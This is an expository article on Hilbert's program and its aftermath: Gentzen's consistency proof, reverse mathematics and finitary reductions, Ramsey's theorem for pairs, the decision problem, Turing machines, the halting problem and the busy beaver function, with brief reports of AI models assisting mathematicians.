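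### Does Gentzen's proof assume more than it secures?

In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that PA was inconsistent and that Gentzen's proof did not reassure him. Chow reports Voevodsky's objection that Gentzen justified his induction principle only by calling it self-evident, even though Gödel's theorem shows that the usual kinds of induction cannot prove it. Chow replies that Gentzen did give an argument, similar to the four steps above, and that most mathematicians would find nothing unusual in it.

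Neither PA nor Gentzen's theory, PRA with quantifier-free induction up to ε₀, contains the other. Gentzen's theory does not prove PA's induction axioms for all formulas, but it is stronger in another sense, because it proves PA consistent and PA does not prove it consistent. If PA did, it could use Hilbert's argument about Fermat's last theorem to conclude that Con(PA), which Gentzen's theory proves, is true. PA would then have proved its own consistency. Someone who trusts only what PA proves has no reason to trust induction up to ε₀.

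Gentzen's proof requires a more limited kind of assumption than PA does. PA has an induction axiom for every formula, including formulas that no calculation can decide, whereas Gentzen's principle concerns only calculable sequences of finite expressions. Joosten (2012), in *Π⁰₁-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic*, describes the proof as isolating the part that is not finitist.

The four-step argument, however, goes beyond calculation. Step 1 asserts that the leading exponents become constant from some point on, and in general no program can find that point. The assertion also has quantifiers, and their number grows with the height of the tower. Someone who rejects induction for complex formulas therefore cannot accept this argument for the whole of ε₀. Zach likewise argues that the notations and their order are finitary, and that the doubt concerns only whether finitary reasoning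 can show that the order has no infinite descent.

Finitary reasoning can show that every descending sequence of pairs or triples ends. Tait's account of finitism puts the limit at ω^ω, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ by finitary means. Goodstein claimed that for each tower of ω's one could give a "finite constructive proof" that every descent below it ends, but Bernays warned him in 1943 that the difficulties already begin at ω^ω^ω.

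So Gentzen's proof will not persuade someone who doubts induction in general. It is more useful to someone who finds it clear that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0 but is unsure whether a formula with twenty alternating quantifiers has a definite meaning. The proof gives that person a reason to believe PA is consistent that does not depend on the meaning of such formulas.

Rejecting the principle because PA might be inconsistent also means doubting some ordinary analysis. Harvey Friedman announced a proof that if PA is inconsistent, so is a weak base theory combined with the standard result that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Some sceptics accept this consequence. In 2011 Edward Nelson of Princeton claimed to have derived a contradiction from a small part of PRA itself, but Daniel Tausk and Terence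 Tao independently found an error. Gentzen's proof could not have refuted Nelson's claim, because it uses PRA throughout.

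## How much ordinary mathematics can be justified by finitary means?

Gentzen proved the consistency of all of PA, but his proof uses methods that go beyond finitary ones, or at least reach their disputed limit. Since the 1970s, logicians have also studied how much mathematics Hilbert's finitary methods can justify, and they can now say whether a finitist may use many individual theorems.

### Reducing one theory to another

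Let S be a theory that uses infinite sets and T a theory that one already trusts. S *reduces* to T for a class of sentences if some procedure turns every S-proof of a sentence in the class into a T-proof of the same sentence, and a finitary argument shows that the procedure always works. S is then conservative over T for these sentences. If T is PRA, which Tait identifies with finitary reasoning, then a finitist can prove, without infinite sets, every finitary statement in the class that S proves.

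This achieves part of what Hilbert wanted. If S proved 0 = 1, the procedure would produce a PRA-proof of 0 = 1, so PRA proves that S is consistent if PRA is. PRA does not prove outright that S is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot if S contains PRA. But a finitist already relies on PRA, so using S adds no risk of contradiction.

PRA does prove the consistency of a few theories outright. In a posting on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *Hilbert's program and RCF*, Simpson quotes Harvey Friedman's example of elementary algebra and geometry, formalized as the theory of real closed fields. No formula in the language of this theory defines the whole numbers among the real numbers, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to it, and it cannot express most of number theory.

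### Second-order arithmetic and reverse mathematics

Finding out which theorems a finitist may use requires a language that can state them. Second-order arithmetic, or Z₂, can state them because it has variables for sets of natural numbers. A number can code a fraction, and a set of numbers can code a sequence of fractions that converges to a real number. Other sets can code continuous functions by listing which small intervals each function maps into which. Z₂ has no variables for arbitrary sets of real numbers, but Hilbert and Bernays showed that it is more than adequate for classical analysis.

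For every formula φ(n) of its language, Z₂ has an axiom stating that the set of numbers satisfying φ exists. In the 1970s Friedman asked which of these axioms particular theorems need. Proving a theorem from an axiom shows that the axiom is enough. Deriving the axiom from the theorem, over a weak base theory that does not prove the theorem, shows that the axiom is necessary. Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed this method into *reverse mathematics*.

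The base theory, RCA₀, combines the basic laws of arithmetic with the induction of IΣ₁, and guarantees the existence only of sets that a program can compute from sets already given. Most theorems that logicians have studied are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent over it to one of four stronger systems.

| System | Sets it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | those that a program can compute from given sets | A continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between. |
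| WKL₀ | also a path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Heine–Borel: if infinitely many open intervals cover the points from 0 to 1, finitely many of them do. |
| ACA₀ | all sets definable by quantifying over numbers | Bolzano–Weierstrass: every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. |
| ATR₀ | also the results of repeating such definitions along any well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one is as long as the other or as a beginning of it. |
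| Π¹₁-CA₀ | also those definable by "for every set X" before a formula about X and numbers | Every closed set of real numbers is a countable set together with a closed set that has no isolated points. |

Each system contains the ones above it. RCA₀ proves the example in its row, and each of the other examples is equivalent over RCA₀ to its system's main axiom.

### Weak König's lemma

A *tree* here is a set of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of each of its members. Weak König's lemma, the main axiom of WKL₀, states that every infinite tree has an infinite path, meaning an infinite sequence whose finite initial segments all belong to the tree. This seems obvious because whenever an infinite tree branches, at least one side must be infinite, and the path can always follow that side, but no algorithm can determine in general which side it is.

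Gödel's first theorem gives an example of an infinite tree that a program can compute but whose infinite paths no program can compute, assuming PA is consistent. We list all the sentences of arithmetic and read a row of 0s and 1s as decisions about them, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A row of length n is in the tree if no proof with a code below n derives a contradiction from PA together with these decisions. A program can check this, and the tree is infinite if PA is consistent. An infinite path through it would decide every sentence without contradiction. If a program could compute such a path, the accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent formal theory containing PA, which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem rules out.

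Infinite paths of this kind are also central to the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem, because a complete and consistent theory can be used to build a structure that satisfies the axioms. Over RCA₀, weak König's lemma is equivalent to both the completeness theorem and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves some point fixed. Brouwer could not accept the fixed-point theorem on his intuitionist principles.

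The Heine–Borel theorem and weak König's lemma can each be derived from the other. To derive the theorem from the lemma, suppose that a list of open intervals covers everything from 0 to 1 but no finite part of the list does. Halve the stretch from 0 to 1 repeatedly, and label each piece with a row of 0s and 1s, where 0 means the left half and 1 the right, so that 01 is the piece from 1/4 to 1/2. Put a row of length n in the tree if the first n intervals fail to cover its piece. The first n intervals never cover everything, so the tree has rows of every length, and weak König's lemma gives an infinite path. The pieces along this path shrink to a single point. Some interval on the list contains that point and, because it is open, also contains all the pieces from some stage on. Once n is large enough for this interval to be among the first n, the path's row of length n cannot be in the tree,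 which is a contradiction.

For the reverse direction, assume the Heine–Borel theorem and suppose that some infinite tree has no infinite path.

1. Remove the open middle third of the stretch from 0 to 1, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. Rows of 0s and 1s again name the remaining pieces, and each infinite sequence names one point.
2. Every infinite sequence leaves the tree at some stage. For each row that has just left it, take an open interval slightly wider than the row's piece, but too narrow to reach any other piece of that size.
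3. Together with the removed middle thirds, these intervals cover everything from 0 to 1, so by Heine–Borel finitely many of them do.
4. Every sequence therefore leaves the tree by some fixed stage, and the tree is finite, contrary to the assumption.

### Friedman's theorem

Weak König's lemma guarantees infinite paths that in some cases no program can compute, but Friedman showed that every Π₂ statement proved in WKL₀, the system that includes the lemma, also has a finitary proof. If WKL₀ proves "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where a calculation can check A, then PRA proves A(x, f(x)) for some primitive recursive function f.

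One way to see this starts from a theorem of Leo Harrington, which says that if F(X) quantifies only over numbers and WKL₀ proves F(X) for every set X, then RCA₀ does too. To prove the theorem, suppose RCA₀ does not prove F(X) for every X. By the completeness theorem, some countable structure satisfies the axioms of RCA₀ and contains a set X for which F(X) is false. If an infinite binary tree in the structure has no path there, add a suitable one, and repeat until every infinite binary tree has a path, including the trees that come in along the way. The enlarged structure satisfies WKL₀. It has the same numbers as before, so F(X) is still false, and WKL₀ does not prove F(X) for every X.

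The new paths must preserve induction. The structure may contain infinite "numbers", and a badly chosen path G could define a collection of numbers with no smallest member. Harrington avoided this by thinning out the tree before choosing G. Take a bound b and a property P(x) of the form "there is a y such that…" that depends on G. For each set S of numbers below b, consider the rows of the tree that have not yet made P true of any member of S. Choose S as large as possible such that these rows still form an infinite tree, and discard all the other rows. P is now false of every member of S. Adding any other x below b to S would leave only a finite tree, so every remaining path makes P(x) true at some stage. The numbers below b with the property P are therefore the same whichever remaining path is chosen as G. They form a finite set in the original structure, which has a smallest member unless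 it is empty. Harrington repeated this step for every property and bound in turn.

This leaves the arithmetic of IΣ₁, which Charles Parsons reduced to PRA. Gentzen's cut elimination turns an IΣ₁-proof of a Π₂ statement into one whose inductions concern only formulas of the form "there is a y such that A(x, y)". Such an induction needs a number c that works for 0 and a function g that turns any y that works for x into one that works for x + 1. The function h with

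h(0) = c
h(x + 1) = g(x, h(x))

is primitive recursive, and PRA proves A(x, h(x)) by induction without quantifiers. Calculations of this kind replace all the existence claims in the proof.

Harrington's argument is not finitary, because it is about infinite structures that nobody can write down. A finitist needs an explicit transformation of proofs and a proof in PRA that the transformation works. Wilfried Sieg gave such a transformation, using a method like Gentzen's.

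### How far the reduction extends

*Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson 1988), first presented at a 1985 symposium, argues that these results realize a large part of the program. It lists theorems that WKL₀ proves, including that a continuous function on a closed rectangle attains a maximum, that ordinary differential equations have local solutions, and that every countable field has an algebraic closure. WKL₀ can also handle contour integration, which number theorists often use, so any Π₂ theorem about numbers that they prove with it has an "elementary" proof in PRA. Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits into WKL₀ or other systems that are conservative over PRA for Π₂ statements. He gave no count to support the figure, so it is best taken as an expert's impression.

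Reverse mathematics helped find such theorems. The textbook proof that differential equations have solutions uses the Ascoli lemma, which is equivalent to ACA₀. Simpson tried to derive ACA₀ from the existence of solutions and failed, which suggested that a weaker system might be enough. He then found a proof in WKL₀ that is much harder than the textbook one.

The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem cannot be justified by finitary means. Let f be a function that lists infinitely many natural numbers without repetition, and let cₙ be the sum of 2^(−f(i)) for i from 0 to n. These sums increase and never exceed 2. By Bolzano–Weierstrass a subsequence converges, so the sums have a limit c. To find out whether f lists a number k, we can choose n so that c − cₙ is less than 2^(−k). If f listed k after stage n, that term alone would add 2^(−k) to the sum, which is more than c − cₙ. So f lists k only if k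 is among f(0), …, f(n).

The theorem provides the set of all numbers that f lists, even when no program can decide what is in it. Any infinite set defined by "there is a number such that…", followed by a condition that a calculation can check, has such a listing. Repeating the argument handles one more quantifier each time and so gives all the sets of ACA₀. ACA₀ contains PA, and PA proves that PRA is consistent. Therefore no finitary argument can reduce RCA₀ with Bolzano–Weierstrass to PRA.

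### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Ramsey's theorem for pairs is a well-known theorem that does not match any of the five systems. If every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, then by this theorem there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. For example, if a pair is red when one number divides the other and blue otherwise, the powers of 2 form an all-red set and the primes form an all-blue one.

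The same theorem for triples is equivalent to ACA₀. In 1995 David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman showed that the version for pairs is weaker, and later work showed that it neither implies weak König's lemma nor follows from it. Jeffry Hirst had proved in 1987 that the version for pairs implies BΣ₂, which over RCA₀ is equivalent to the infinite pigeonhole principle, that if all the numbers are coloured with finitely many colours, some colour occurs infinitely often. In 2001 Peter Cholak, Carl Jockusch and Slaman showed that the arithmetical consequences of the version for pairs all follow from IΣ₂, which allows induction for formulas with one more alternation of quantifiers than IΣ₁. BΣ₂ proves no Π₂ statements beyond those of PRA, but IΣ₂ proves that PRA is consistent, so these results left open whether a finitist could use the theorem for pairs.

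Patey and Yokoyama (2016) showed in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* that WKL₀ together with Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is conservative over PRA for Π₂ statements. Their proof replaces infinite sets with suitably large finite ones. A finite set is ω-large if the number of its members exceeds its smallest member, as in {3, 5, 8, 13}. It is ω^(n + 1)-large if removing its smallest member m leaves a set that splits into m successive ω^n-large blocks. For every k there is an n such that IΣ₁ proves that, however the pairs from an ω^n-large set of numbers above 3 are coloured with two colours, some ω^k-large subset has pairs of only one colour. Kołodziejczyk and Yokoyama (2018) later showed in *Some upper bounds on ordinal-valued Ramsey numbers for colourings of pairs* that n = 300k is enough.

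Patey and Yokoyama also showed that their result is provable in PRA. The claim that every proof in the stronger theory has a counterpart in the weaker one is a Π₂ statement about codes of proofs. They therefore only needed to prove it in WKL₀, since Friedman's theorem then guarantees a proof in PRA.

They left open whether the theorem has any arithmetical consequences beyond those of BΣ₂. Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama (2024), in *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness*, showed that BΣ₂ is enough if one also assumes that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. Patey (2026), in *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem*, reports that Hank Yu-Shiang Hwang has proved this without the assumption. Patey proves the corresponding result for a pigeonhole principle about trees, which settles a long-standing open question, and credits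 one of the core lemmas to the AI model Claude Opus 5.5.

For any particular number of colours, Ramsey's theorem for pairs follows from the two-colour version, because one can merge colours and separate them again one at a time. But Slaman and Yokoyama (2017) showed in *The strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colors* that the single statement covering every finite number of colours has the arithmetical strength of BΣ₃. Since BΣ₃ proves PRA consistent, that statement does not reduce to PRA.

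### Is PRA the right standard?

Simpson assumed, following Tait, that finitary reasoning coincides with PRA. For someone who agrees with Parsons that even exponentiation is not finitary, a reduction to PRA does not go far enough. Simpson considered the opposite worry, that PRA is too narrow, and replied that accepting a few faster-growing functions would hardly change the list of reducible theorems. This is plausible for small extensions, since theorems that WKL₀ does not prove often need the much stronger ACA₀. It fails on Kreisel's account, where the finitist accepts every function that PA proves to be defined for all inputs. ACA₀ proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA, so the functions that one can extract from proofs using Bolzano–Weierstrass would also be finitary.

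Eastaugh (2018) calls this use of reverse mathematics *foundational analysis* and applies it to the predicative mathematics of Feferman and Schütte as well as to Simpson's finitism.

The boundary also depends on the base theory, an objection raised in 1999 in another posting titled *Hilbert's program and RCF*. Deriving ACA₀ from a theorem shows that the theorem is too strong *in combination with RCA₀*. Yokoyama's later work on a weaker base theory, RCA₀*, supports this. RCA₀* has exponentiation but lacks the induction of IΣ₁, and adding weak König's lemma and Ramsey's theorem for triples to it yields no new Π₂ statements. Ramsey's theorem is weaker in this setting because RCA₀* does not prove that an unbounded set has as many members as there are numbers. A finitist may still use either RCA₀ or Ramsey's theorem for triples over RCA₀*, but the two together give ACA₀, so there is no single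 largest theory that reduces to PRA.

### How long are the finitary proofs?

Simpson admitted that proofs in WKL₀ can be much more complicated than the usual ones. He compared them to the nineteenth-century reconstruction of calculus without infinitely small quantities, which Hilbert had taken as a model.

A harder problem is that translating a WKL₀-proof into PRA can make it far longer. The large increase comes from removing induction on existence claims, because the step from IΣ₁ to PRA can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the original proof. Patey and Yokoyama note that weak König's lemma does not shorten proofs significantly compared with IΣ₁, so removing the infinite sets adds little length. They did not know whether Ramsey's theorem for pairs shortens proofs significantly, but later work, including *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences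 of RT²₂* (2026), gives efficient ways to eliminate it.

When the PRA-proof is too long for anyone to write out, the finitist knows only that it exists. To conclude that the statement is true, she also needs the principle that whatever PRA proves is true. PRA does not prove this principle, because its instance for 0 = 1 amounts to the consistency of PRA. Most people who trust individual PRA-proofs would accept the principle without hesitation, but Tait's finitist cannot endorse PRA as a whole.

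### Belief or only use?

Simpson claimed that the reduction shows the finitary conclusions of infinitary proofs to be true of the real world, and that this also makes the infinitary formulas within those proofs more reliable. He did not claim that the reduction makes the proofs more likely to be formally correct.

The claim about conclusions is sound if one trusts PRA. The claim about the infinitary formulas is much weaker, because theories that contradict each other can pass the same test. For example, RCA₀ plus the axiom that every set is computable refutes weak König's lemma, since RCA₀ proves that some computable infinite binary tree has no computable path. Yet this theory is also conservative over PRA for Π₂ statements, because adding only its computable sets turns any model of IΣ₁ into a model of the theory. A finitist can safely use either this theory or WKL₀ to prove facts about numbers,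 but she cannot believe both. Anyone who thinks that infinite binary trees have infinite paths needs another reason, such as the argument that one can start at the root and always choose a side with infinitely many nodes.

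## Can an algorithm decide every mathematical question?

Hilbert also hoped for a mechanical method of answering mathematical questions. In their 1928 logic textbook, he and Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asks for a procedure that determines whether a given first-order formula is valid. A first-order formula combines properties of objects and relations between them with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". It is *valid* if it is true in every domain of objects, whatever the properties and relations are. For example, "If there is someone whom everyone loves, then everyone loves someone" is valid. The converse, "If everyone loves someone, then there is someone whom everyone loves", is not valid, because it is false in a domain of two people who each love only themselves.

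Such a procedure would also settle many questions outside pure logic. A sentence S follows from finitely many axioms exactly when "if the axioms are true, then S" is valid, and a finite list of axioms is enough even for a strong version of set theory.

According to Mancosu and Zach (2015), in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem*, the word *Entscheidungsproblem* may have first appeared in public in a talk that Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann gave in Göttingen in May 1921. Behmann remarked that the rules of logic give "only what one may do, and not what one should do". He wanted rules that determine every step of a calculation and leave no need for thought, and he expected them to turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Von Neumann took this consequence as a reason to doubt that such rules exist, and Weyl wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever discover this philosopher's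 stone.

### Half a procedure, and some whole ones

Gödel's completeness theorem gives half of what Hilbert wanted, because a search through all proofs eventually finds one for any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, the search never ends. One could also search the finite domains for one where the formula is false, but some formulas are false only in infinite domains. For example, "if < is transitive and nothing is less than itself, then some object has nothing above it" is true in every finite domain but false for the natural numbers.

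Logicians found complete decision procedures for some kinds of formula. Leopold Löwenheim in 1915, and Behmann independently in 1921, found one for formulas that contain only properties of single objects, such as "is red", and no relations, such as "loves". Hilbert and Bernays taught a simpler proof in 1922–23. With k properties there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of object. If a formula without equality is false in some domain, it stays false when we keep only one object of each kind, so we need only check domains with up to 2ᵏ objects.

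In 1928 Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel published a method for deciding whether a formula with relations is true in some domain, if the formula has the form "there are x₁, …, xₖ such that for all y₁, …, yₘ, A", where A has no quantifiers. If such a formula is true in a domain, it stays true when every object except x₁, …, xₖ is removed, because the "for all" part then covers fewer objects. The method therefore needs to check only domains with at most k objects (or one object, if k is 0). A formula is valid exactly when its negation is true in no domain, so the method also decides validity for the negations of these formulas.

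### What counts as a procedure?

Anyone could recognise these methods as procedures, but proving that no procedure works for all formulas requires a definition that covers every possible procedure. Behmann had stressed that the calculation must be deterministic but, as Mancosu and Zach note, he did not analyse what such a calculation is. Emil Post worked towards a definition in the 1920s but did not publish it.

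In 1935 Alonzo Church of Princeton proposed that the functions a person can calculate by following rules are exactly those that can be defined in his λ-calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. The expression λx.M stands for the function that takes x to M, and one calculates its value by putting the input in place of x in M. Numbers are functions too, and 2 is the function that applies another function twice. The functions definable in the λ-calculus turned out to be the same as the *general recursive* functions, which Gödel had defined in 1934 by systems of equations. In 1936 Church proved that no such function solves the decision problem.

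Gödel had told Church in 1934 that he found the λ-calculus proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. The agreement between the two definitions was evidence for each, but both might have left out the same thing.

Alan Turing, then 23 and working in Cambridge, started with a person calculating on squared paper. At the time, "computer" meant a person who did calculations.

- She uses finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart.
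- She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. To check whether two long rows of 9s have the same length, she has to count them off piece by piece.
- Her next step depends only on what she sees and on her state of mind, and there are only finitely many relevant states. She could write her state down as a note and let someone else continue.
- In one step she changes a limited number of symbols and moves a limited distance.

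One can divide such steps until each consists of reading one square, writing a symbol there, moving to a neighbouring square and passing to a new state. A *Turing machine* does just this on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Here is a table for a machine with two states, A and B:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
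| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

If it starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it moves right, left, left, left, right and right, and halts after these six steps with four 1s on the tape.

Turing's analysis convinced Gödel because it derives the definition of computability from what a person does when calculating. In 1946 Gödel also pointed out that the same functions are computable whichever formal theory we choose, whereas a stronger theory proves more sentences. He later argued that the analysis does not establish a limit on the human mind in general, because a mind may keep developing new states.

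Turing proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that the λ-calculus defines. The claim that these machines can carry out every mechanical procedure is now called the *Church–Turing thesis*. It has no mathematical proof, because it connects a precise concept with an informal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

Turing also described a *universal machine*, which can carry out the computation of any other machine, much as one computer runs many programs. Any machine's table is a finite text, so one can write it on a tape. The universal machine looks up the other machine's current state and symbol in this text, makes the change listed there on its copy of that machine's tape, and repeats.

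### The halting problem

Some machines never halt, and it can be hard to find out which. A program that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8, … and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes will halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that the MIT student Adam Yedidia had built such a machine with 4,888 states. Another machine, with 5,372 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is false. It now appears to run forever. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof in November 2026, and that independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs. A general method for deciding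 whether machines halt would have settled the Riemann hypothesis without any new number theory.

No algorithm can decide every mathematical question, because none can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program p halts on an input x. We could then write a program D that takes a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H returns "halts", D loops forever. If H returns "does not halt", D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

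D can take its own text as input. If D halts on that input, H returned "does not halt", which is false. If D does not halt, H returned "halts", which is also false. So H does not exist.

This resembles the argument that no primitive recursive function e(n, m) can evaluate all the primitive recursive functions. For programs in general, the universal machine can compute e(n, n) + 1. If that is the kth program, it never returns a value at k, so there is no contradiction.

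The theorem is about all programs at once. For any single program, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure, even if nobody knows which. So the theorem does not show that any particular question is unanswerable.

### From machines to logic

To carry the result over to logic, Turing showed how to turn each machine M into a formula that is valid if and only if M performs a certain action. He used printing the symbol 0, but halting works as well. The formula states that if M starts on a blank tape and follows its rules, then at some time it halts. For the machine above, the "if" part includes this clause:

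If at time t the machine is in state A on square s, and s holds 0, then at time t + 1 square s holds 1, all other squares are unchanged, and the machine is in state B on square s + 1.

There is one such clause for each rule, plus a description of the starting position and some laws that keep different times and squares distinct.

1. Suppose M halts after n steps. Applying the clauses n times gives a proof that it halts. The formula is therefore provable, and so it is valid.
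2. Suppose M never halts. If we read "time", "square" and the other terms as describing M's actual run, the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The formula is therefore not valid.

A procedure for validity would thus decide whether any given machine halts on a blank tape. This is as hard as the general halting problem, because a machine can first write its input on the tape. So the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution.

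### Incompleteness from undecidability

Gödel's first theorem also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. The basic link, given in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, is that a complete formal theory is decidable. To decide a sentence, one lists all the proofs until one ends in the sentence or its negation. A more careful version of the argument from the halting problem assumes only that T is a consistent formal theory containing PA.

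1. If a program p halts, T proves that it halts, by copying the calculation.
2. If T proves that p never halts, then p never halts. Otherwise T would also prove that p halts, and it would be inconsistent.
3. Suppose T proved "p never halts" for every program that never halts. We could then run p while listing the proofs of T, and sooner or later either p would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. This would solve the halting problem.
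4. So there is a program that never halts although T does not prove this. If T is Σ₁-sound, it does not prove that the program halts either.

A program can list everything that T proves, but no program can list all the programs that never halt.

Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 gives a specific example. For every computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation turns p into a program that prints the text of p, the theorem gives a program that prints its own text. The proof uses the same kind of self-substitution as the diagonal lemma. A program can therefore use its own text, so there is a program q that searches the proofs of T for a proof that q never halts, and halts if it finds one. If there were such a proof, q would halt, contrary to step 2. So q runs forever, but T cannot prove that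 it does.

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that undecidability extends to every property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs. For example, *Rice's theorem* implies that no program can determine for every program whether it ever returns 0.

To prove the theorem, let g be a program with the property, and suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks it. (If not, we can consider the opposite property.) Given p and x, we can write a program that runs p on x and then does what g does. The new program behaves like g if p halts on x, and otherwise it never returns anything. Deciding whether it has the property would therefore decide whether p halts on x. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or limits on running time, such as whether a program halts on 0 within 100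 steps. It also does not rule out proving that a particular program has a property.

### Decidable fragments and automated provers

The work of Church and Turing founded computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do and compares the difficulty of problems they cannot solve. For instance, a program that could look up the answer to any halting question still could not always decide whether a given program halts on *every* input. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm determines whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert had asked for such an algorithm in his Paris list of 1900.

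Logicians also kept looking for decidable fragments, and for formulas without equality or function symbols they found exactly which orders of quantifiers allow a procedure. One can decide whether such a formula is true in some domain if either all its "there is" quantifiers come first, as in the class of Bernays and Schönfinkel, or its "for every" quantifiers stand together and there are at most two of them. All other patterns are undecidable, including "for every, there is, for every" and three "for every" quantifiers followed by one "there is". Gödel, who helped find the second decidable class, claimed in 1933 that his method still worked with equality, but Warren Goldfarb proved in 1984 that the class with equality is undecidable.

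Some whole theories are also decidable. Alfred Tarski gave a procedure for deciding statements in the elementary algebra of the real numbers, which also covers elementary geometry through coordinates. It removes the quantifiers from a formula one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which a calculation can check for any given b and c.

Today's automated provers rely on these results. We can check a formula without quantifiers by trying every combination of true and false for its parts. *SAT solvers* search these combinations efficiently by setting one part to true, working out what follows, and going back if they reach a contradiction. Jacques Herbrand's theorem of 1930 reduces quantified formulas to this case. A formula whose only quantifiers are "for every" at the front is true in no domain exactly when some finite set of its instances is contradictory.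 For example, "for every x, x has P and f(x) does not" has the instances "a has P and f(a) does not" and "f(a) has P and f(f(a)) does not", which contradict each other about f(a).

Provers such as E and Vampire search for contradictory instances, using *unification* to find the ones that could conflict without trying them all. If there is a contradiction, a systematic search finds it, but if there is none, the search may never end, and no improvement to the prover can guarantee that it will. Engineers often restrict themselves to decidable fragments. Some tools for verifying network protocols, for example, keep their formulas within the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, for which the solver has a procedure that always ends. Other tools check whether programs terminate, and they work in many practical cases, although none can work for every program.

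### The busy beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a sequence of numbers. The *busy beaver function* S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 that halts when started on a tape of 0s. The two-state machine above takes six steps, which is the maximum, so S(2) = 6. The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. Allen Brady determined the value of S(4) in 1983, according to *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* (Aaronson, 2024).

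No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never halts. A computable upper bound on S would work just as well, so none exists. S therefore eventually outgrows every computable function, including the function that gives the lengths of Goodstein's sequences.

To find S(n) for a particular n, one can list all n-state machines, simulate them and discard those that never halt, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains. Identifying the machines that never halt is the hard part. With five states there are 24¹⁰ possible tables, about 63 trillion, because each of the ten entries has 24 options. Filling in each rule only when a run first needs it avoids most of them and left 181,385,789 machines, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs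 and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 bbchallenge, an online collaboration made up largely of volunteers, completed a proof in the proof assistant Coq that determines whether each of these machines halts. A few general methods dealt with almost all of the machines that never halt, but about a dozen needed individual proofs. The longest-running machine that halts, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, takes 47,176,870 steps, so this is S(5). In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet translated most of the proof into Lean with Claude's help, and the translation was complete by the end of the month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

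S(6) is unknown, but it is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, 10^10^…^10. For some of the unsettled six-state machines, deciding whether they halt is a hard problem in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if at any point the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This will never happen if odd and even numbers come up about equally often, as they seem to, but when researchers identified the machine in 2024, nobody knew how to prove that it never halts.

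iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) reported that a system based on Google's Gemini model had found compact arithmetical rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and had proved the rules in Lean. The rules describe exactly how each machine behaves, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts.

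Eventually the usual axioms of mathematics, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), are no longer enough. A machine can search through all proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. The question is how few states such a machine needs. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example of a machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. The construction relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof.

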